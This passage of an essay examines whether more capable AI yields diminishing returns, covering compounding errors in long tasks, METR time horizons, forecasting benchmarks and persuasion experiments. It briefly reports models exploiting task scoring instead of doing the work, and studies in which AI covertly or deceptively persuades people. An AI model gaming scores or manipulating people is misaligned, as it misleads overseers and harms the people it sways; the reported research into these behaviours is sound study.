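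The estimate implies that a model about half the size of another would be 30 points less intelligent. One commenter objected that some developers sell such pairs, and the gap between them doesn't seem that large. The author replied that developers often train the small model on the large one's output, which gives it more ability for its size, and cited a pair of Claude models that scored 130 and 113. Another commenter asked the author what such intelligence would be worth, and they agreed that this depends on how many useful tasks become possible at each new level, which nobody knows.

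*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the same problem of scale that Ord did. Test scores can rank two AI models but can't measure how far apart they are. The claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power therefore depends on accepting IQ as the scale. The claim is based on the observation that, with about ten times as much effective compute, models go from getting most of a typical test wrong to getting most of it right. That observation doesn't depend on IQ.

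### How small gains compound

Many useful jobs take hundreds of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing steps together than with the skills for any single step. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.)

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. If we set this equal to one half and take logarithms, the length of task that it completes half the time is

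H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Mistakes in 10,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 95% | 500 | 14 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

Raising the accuracy of each step (p) by 0.9 percentage points, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, adds 624 steps to the length of task a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing (H). Raising it by another 0.09 points, to 99.99 per cent, adds another 6,238 steps. When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

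*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions make progress look slower than it is. For the length of task to keep doubling from a single step, accuracy on each step has to rise from 50 per cent to 71, then to 84, 92, 96 and 98. A graph of accuracy flattens as it nears 100 per cent, even though the length is growing exponentially. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue instead that models of this kind were doomed because their mistakes pile up.

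The formula can be combined with the power law for loss by assuming that the error rate on each step falls as fast as the avoidable part of the loss, with an exponent of 0.17. A model that can complete 100 steps would then complete 148 with ten times the computing power, 219 with a hundred times and 324 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase removes fewer errors than the one before but adds more steps. Each extra unit of computing power, however, still removes fewer errors and adds fewer steps than the last.

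### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep going on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, but Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes of each model, too few to fit a scaling law.

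Models that reason before they answer did far better. In another test, each model received a whole list of words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the formula gives accuracies of 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent per word. The three models would get almost the same score on a test with one word per question, but GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's.

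The researchers also replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record of earlier answers contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the way it began, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

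Adding up numbers is an artificial task, but something similar seems to happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined recorded failures from three tests of AI agents, which included shopping online and looking up information, and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures followed this pattern.

### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that the first mistake ends the task, so it still holds if a model makes more errors after its own errors. That effect matters in work where mistakes can be repaired, because it makes recovery less likely. However, if accuracy declines as the record gets longer, the model can only complete shorter tasks. If Qwen3-32B had stayed at 99 per cent accuracy, it would have lasted 69 turns.

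Self-correction works in the other direction. If a model finds and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the length becomes

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a model is 99 per cent accurate and repairs nine in ten of its errors, H is 693, the same as for a model that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Telling models to check their work may not be enough to make them repair that many. When Sinha and colleagues tried it, some models improved at first but then ran out of space for their longer answers, and others made new mistakes while checking.

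Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy per step is 99.9 per cent on nine tasks in ten and 90.9 per cent on the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent, but it completes 590-step tasks about half the time. If its accuracy were 99 per cent on every task, it would complete only 69-step tasks that often. The difference arises because most of its mistakes fall in tasks it would fail anyway. Errors do cluster in practice. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take a person about two hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

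*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four, each made up of versions of one puzzle with different names, layouts or other details. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated the chance that it would answer all four versions of a puzzle correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in total. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure.

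| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on one try to 29.4 points when all 16 answers have to be right. Every model does much better than it would if its errors were independent, because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across different questions, though, errors are close to independent. Failing one version of a puzzle only slightly raises the chance of failing another, and in most groups where a leading model makes a mistake, it gets just one version wrong. Long jobs consist mostly of different steps, so the simple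 formula may be roughly right for them.

The error rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Human testers who attempted one version of each puzzle without tools were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models. The study did not measure how often people could get 16 answers in a row right.

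Some tasks need only one successful attempt. A mathematician who can reliably check proofs, for example, can discard the failed attempts. If a model finds a proof 1 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, 69 attempts give it an even chance of success. Raising its success rate to 2 per cent roughly halves the number of attempts needed. Clustered failures make retrying less useful, since a model that always fails a problem in the same way gains nothing from trying again.

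### How long a task models can finish

METR measures the length of a real task by how long skilled people take to do it. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. The model's task horizon is the length at which its chance of success is 50%. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, since models usually finish much faster than people.

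In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

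Horizons have also been growing faster, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year more recently, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their spending on computing power. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

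Effective compute has also been growing about tenfold a year, so task length has recently grown roughly in proportion to it. Measured by task length, then, returns have not been diminishing. The earlier calculation, with an exponent of 0.17, predicted that task length would grow by only 48 per cent for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Therefore, either mistakes on real tasks must have become rarer much faster than errors in predicting text, or models must have become better at repairing their mistakes. Practice on whole tasks could explain either change.

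However, the difficulty of a task for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it does not explain the growth since then, which was in the range beyond 30 minutes.

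The longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra reports that the twelve-hour estimate had a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that models could do nearly all the tasks in even an enlarged set, the same problem that affects MMLU-Pro. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

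*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest study, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good. A score near zero could mean that models will stay bad at such work, or only that they are still on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve.

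Horizons are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which few employers would accept. By the simple formula, the tasks a model completes 99 per cent of the time are only 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, a working week, would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 35 minutes. Clustered errors make this figure unreliable, and METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

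### One index for many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as Ho and colleagues did. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record.

The index has risen steadily each year while effective compute has grown tenfold a year, as it would if it followed the logarithm of compute. The index and the task horizons may even reflect the same progress, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows tenfold every year rises in a straight line. Lewis's objection also applies to the index, so neither the straight line nor any bend in it is enough to show how fast ability is growing.

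Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but says this acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps to develop the models.

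### More time to think

Users can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested 11 models at several settings on 820 problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. In one problem, a historian asks where a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955 took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States introduced in 1963, so the letter is probably a fake.

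Six of the models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 units of ability when they moved from the low setting to the high one. On a question of ordinary steepness, that would raise a model's expected score from 50 per cent to between 65 and 71 per cent. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units from going one setting higher still, which is within the margin of error of zero and would raise a score of 50 per cent to 50.3.

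Unlike the plateau on MMLU-Pro, this one cannot come from the test's maximum score, because even the strongest model got full marks on only about 39 per cent of the problems. Extra reasoning time stopped helping GPT 5.4 Pro while most of the problems were still unsolved, though a better model might solve them in the same time.

Whether extra reasoning helps depends on the task as well as the model. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 55 per cent of the mathematical and rule-following puzzles correctly all 16 times at its low setting, and 98 per cent at its high setting. On puzzles about pictures, which caused most of the errors across all models, it improved only from 67 to 70 per cent. A model that has misread a picture can reason for a long time from that mistake. Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and did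 no better overall. On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

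## Forecasting and persuasion: are people already near the limit?

Chess and Go programs became far better than the best human players, but AI may not be able to gain such a lead at tasks where chance decides much of the result. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines win at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend on such speed. They think that in many other areas the "irreducible error" is high because events are partly random, and that people already do about as well as possible.

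As examples, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained people would preferably work in teams and use simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction isn't fully precise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

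This is close to a claim of zero returns. If it is right, an agent far more intelligent than any person would gain almost nothing from its extra intelligence in forecasting and persuasion, two skills that people use to get power.

### Error that nobody can avoid

Researchers usually grade a forecast with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability that the forecaster gave and what happened. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose that the best possible estimate of an event's chance, given all the information available, is q, and a forecaster says p. Over many such events, the average score is

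q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's expected squared error has an irreducible part, which even a perfect forecaster would have, and an avoidable part. If the true probability of an event is 70 per cent, the irreducible part is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60 per cent adds only 0.01 to it. Good and excellent forecasters therefore get similar scores, and it takes a great many questions to tell them apart.

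Equal scores don't show that anyone has reached the limit. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probability for every event, so if two forecasters tie but disagree, both still have some avoidable error.

The irreducible part of the error also depends on what information people have. Suppose a poll could sort these 70 per cent events into two equal groups, one with a 90 per cent chance and the other with a 50 per cent chance. Anyone with the poll could reduce the average error to 0.17. An agent that is better at finding information may therefore reduce error that nobody else can, unless the event is random in a way no information could resolve.

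### Weather and the limits of precision

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose they double every two days. If the first measurement is off by e, the error after t days is e · 2^(t/2). It reaches the largest tolerable error, E, when

t = 2 · log₂(E / e)

Measuring ten times more precisely cuts e to a tenth, which adds 2 · log₂10 days, or about 6.6 days, of useful forecast. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, although it is presumably harder to achieve. The length of a useful forecast therefore grows with the logarithm of precision, so returns diminish but there is no ceiling.

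The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz treated it as a mixture of large and small swirls. Errors grow faster in the small swirls and then spread to the larger ones. Measuring ever smaller features still extends the forecast, but each step adds less time than the one before.

Suppose that an error in features half the size of the largest weather systems takes five days to spoil the forecast for those systems. In the standard theory of turbulence, each further halving in size cuts the time that an error needs to spread to the next size up by 37 per cent. Successive halvings of the smallest features that forecasters can measure would then extend the forecast by 5 days, 3.1 days, 2.0 days and so on, and even an infinite number of halvings would add only 13.5 days in total. The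 first five add 12.2 days, the next five add 1.2 days, and all the rest together add about three hours, so measuring still smaller features would barely extend the forecast. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict the largest weather patterns a few weeks ahead, but a single cumulus cloud only about an hour ahead.

In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days, about twice the traditional limit. Nobody could make a real forecast this way, because the adjustments require knowing the later weather. The same adjusted conditions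 cut the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent, so many of the adjustments must have made up for GraphCast's own faults.

Such models have a deeper problem as tests of Lorenz's limit, which comes from the fast growth of tiny errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig added tiny errors to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions, and the errors grew much more slowly than they do in models built on physics. A model without this fast growth would suggest that there is no limit, even if the atmosphere has one.

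Everyday forecasts are still short of any such limit. Trained hurricane forecasters, for example, had decades of experience and powerful computers but were not near the limit for predicting a storm's path. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and that Google DeepMind's model now predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, this model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 per cent better than the center's official forecasts, but predicted their strength only about as well.

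### Long-term plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but further ahead both do no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same of plans that run for years and depend on the behavior of many people. They therefore expect extra skill to help an engineer, whose bridge or software others can check before using it, much more than the head of a company or a country.

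The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises people who want to become superforecasters, the forecasters with the best tournament records, to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions on which nobody can beat chance, and to work on those in between. The questions he says to skip are again at the two flat ends of the S-shaped curve, but here the upper limit on difficulty comes from the world and would be the same for a more able agent.

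Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing companies, one made up entirely of AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, but the human-led company would also have AI to do that work. The all-AI company could therefore have an advantage only in long-term strategy, and they expect that advantage to be small or absent.

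The mathematics of chaos supports part of this. An agent that measures a thousand times more precisely than its rivals can predict further ahead by roughly the time it takes errors to double ten times. If errors in predicting an economy doubled every month, the agent would have a lead of about ten months. That would be valuable, but not enough to support a secret ten-year plan in which every step depends on the last.

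However, reaching a long-term goal doesn't always require a long-range forecast. Drivers can't predict the traffic an hour ahead, but they get home by watching the road and correcting their course. An agent that notices changes sooner and responds better could reach a distant goal through thousands of short-term decisions, where Barak and Edelman agree that skill helps. They could reply that people with AI advisers would correct their course just as quickly, but that holds only if the people don't slow their advisers down.

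One reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that worked, so the sceptic has to show that none would. Another denied that scientists have short-term goals, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, whose outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not clearly useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasts of political events are a more direct test, because people have made and scored thousands of them. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best models seemed to beat the website's human crowd but still did clearly worse than a group of experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician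 Nate Silver expected AI to take another 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

Cowen was right, or very nearly. The institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so that they can't have seen the answers. The benchmark's scale gives 100 per cent for perfect forecasts and 50 per cent for uninformed guesses, according to Epoch AI. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from this standard. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions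 often call for judgement about one-off events.

The institute calls this a tie and warns that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for how hard each set was. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, while AI developers now know what kinds of questions to prepare for. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. They also expect that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually pass by luck.

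Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection about subject matter is strong here. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical events, so a good forecast of a share price or a temperature isn't evidence against it.

*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, uses a different standard, the score of 70.93 that a forecaster would get by just copying the market price. Of 527 AI and human entries, 442 did significantly worse, so most AI systems would have done better by copying. But the superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the price and Cassi's best system 5.67 above, so the market price, which combines the views of many people with money at stake, was not the limit either.

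The margin between language models and human crowds can be very thin. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a study in which a language model got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions and the human crowd got 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had corrected the model's probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence but had not corrected the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

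Metaculus runs the contest closest to the one Narayanan and Kapoor described. It compares the combined forecasts of professional forecasters with those of a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
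| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals did better than their team's narrow lead suggests, since four of the ten beat every bot. But professionals took six of the top ten places in the combined ranking, down from nine the season before. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was leading a public tournament on the same website, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

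*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, these results support "soon-to-be" at most. AI has caught up with teams of trained people but has not clearly passed them, so the prediction has survived so far. The bots' jump from −20.0 to −1.3 in a year is little guide to what happens next. If trained people are near the limit, the bots' score should now level off close to zero while AI keeps improving at other things. If people were only the best forecasters so far, the score should keep rising, as AI's performance did in chess. AI drew level only in 2026, so it will take several more seasons to tell.

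Most of these questions are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what each of its options would lead to. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities that researchers still have to test. These forecasts are harder to grade, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won. Conditional forecasts also matter most for Barak and Edelman's argument, so equal scores on ForecastBench don't show how an AI would compare with people at strategy.

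### What a small lead is worth

Even if people are near the limit of forecasting skill, being slightly closer to it can be very profitable in a market. Suppose a ticket that pays €1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the true chance of the event is 70 per cent. A perfect forecaster who buys such tickets makes an average profit of 10 cents on each, even though their average Brier score on these events is 0.21, only slightly better than the market's 0.22.

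A bettor who knows the true chance can make their money grow fastest in the long run by staking a quarter of it on each such event. A win multiplies the bettor's money by 1.167 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. The market's error on each event is small, but the gains compound, so 70 wins and 30 losses in 100 bets leave the bettor with 1.167⁷⁰ × 0.75³⁰ times the original sum, or nearly nine times.

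In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. With the lead in this example, that would take about 500 bets. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results. Such growth also can't continue for long, because large bets push the price towards the true chance and a limited number of people are willing to take the other side. If many traders use equally good AI, prices will already reflect its forecasts, and no one will have a lead.

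Another reason contests reward small leads is that the winner takes the whole prize. A company that bids slightly more accurately than its rival for an oil field gets the field, and the rival gets nothing. The winner's gain depends on being ahead, so it can be large even if both companies' estimates are close to the best possible.

In most other decisions, a forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does. A shopkeeper who would insure against a flood whether the chance was 6 or 7 per cent gains nothing from knowing which figure is right. Even if more forecasting skill barely improves accuracy, that improvement may be worth a lot to a trader and nothing to the shopkeeper.

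### Single messages and conversations

Barak and Edelman are just as sceptical about persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. The early evidence on AI seemed to support this view. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 short messages on ten US political issues, then measured the messages' effect on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points out of 100. Making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points.

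The largest models gained even less from their size than the trend across all the models suggests. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was probably more than 40 times smaller. Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that small models sometimes wrote incoherent text or went off topic, and that once they accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The largest models already wrote coherently every time, so they could not improve further in this respect. None of the models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

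These results concern one short message from models that nobody had trained to persuade. They don't test the part of the prediction about self-interest, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. The researchers who wrote the human messages also weren't professional persuaders.

A conversation gives a persuader more ways to change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with several kinds of human persuaders. Each persuader exchanged typed messages with a stranger about a political issue, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers measured how far the stranger's opinion moved on a 0–100 scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

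| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to study them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly after the coaching, but this may have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

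The AI won largely by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups this number closely predicted persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

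If the whole difference comes from the number of claims, tripling that number added about four points. Each extra claim therefore adds less, but a machine can add claims so easily that it still gains.

This result is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They thought speed was irrelevant in most areas outside games, but it decided the contest in persuasion. Trained people working alone were not near the limit of what a persuader can do in 14 minutes. But at equal speed and length, the AI was no better than the coached debaters, as we would expect if people are already good at choosing what to say. Nobody tested a team of debaters who shared the typing and had prepared text ready to send, and the prediction arguably allows for such help.

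The effects also faded. When the researchers asked the same people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor care about whether AI can persuade people to do things that harm them. They had dismissed an earlier experiment, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity of their own accord. The same objection applies to the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising company tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the company had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This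 shows that the AI's advantage extends from opinions to actions, but donating part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's self-interest.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. Others had a partner who, on about half the questions, tried to talk them into a wrong answer. With a misleading human partner, who earned a bonus for succeeding, people got 62 per cent right. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, they got 55 per cent. The AI reduced people's accuracy by about twice as much as a human did, which also lowered their pay.

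The human partners had a reason to try hard but no training, so this is not the comparison the prediction requires. People who were misled also believed the wrong answer, rather than knowingly acting against their own interest. Fraud works the same way, but the stakes here were far lower. The AI's advantage also shrank with repetition. At first, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human partners, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. People who had confidently rejected one of its false answers trusted it less from then on.

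Google DeepMind researchers used larger and more varied groups in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. After talking to an AI with a hidden goal, people could commit money to what they had decided. The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't reliably make it more successful. The comparison group read information cards, so the study doesn't show whether a trained person would have done better or worse than the AI.

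None of these experiments compares AI with trained persuaders when the person being persuaded has something serious to lose, and researchers can't easily run such an experiment for ethical reasons. This part of the prediction is still open, though the results on opinions and small sums give little reason to expect people to stay ahead of AI.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Being persuasive brings power only if people listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation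 in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be chance, although a more detailed measure of opinion showed a small effect.

The models behind the chatbot could be more persuasive than this. In a separate test, both substantially changed people's views on basic income in a single open conversation. In everyday use, however, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had picked the subject because it fits into talk about jobs and money. After the first five weeks, they also added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Still, 40 per cent of users never saw the message. The rest saw a few sentences in a conversation about something else, and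 users with more such conversations were no more persuaded.

This experiment tests whether better performance leads to more power. It doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because no human persuader took part and participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The bottleneck was people's attention, and a more intelligent chatbot can't make someone ask about welfare policy when they want a recipe. It could raise the subject more often, but users noticed even these few attempts, and were more likely than other users to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it.

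Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of 1 point could still matter in a close election. If 1 per cent of voters in a two-way vote switch sides, all in the same direction, the gap changes by 2 points. That would reverse a result of 50.9 to 49.1 per cent, but not one of 52 to 48.

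## Mathematics and the economy in 2026

In 2026, AI solved famous mathematical problems faster than people ever had, while output per hour in the American economy grew at close to its usual rate. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, described this contrast in July, soon after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He wrote that few people had expected AI to affect mathematicians before truck drivers, yet the United States had slightly more long-distance trucking jobs than a decade earlier.

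### A third of the best-known open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people who relied heavily on them. The previous record for a whole year was four. Fewer than 32 were solved in total from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, so the recent pace was at least 68 times as fast.

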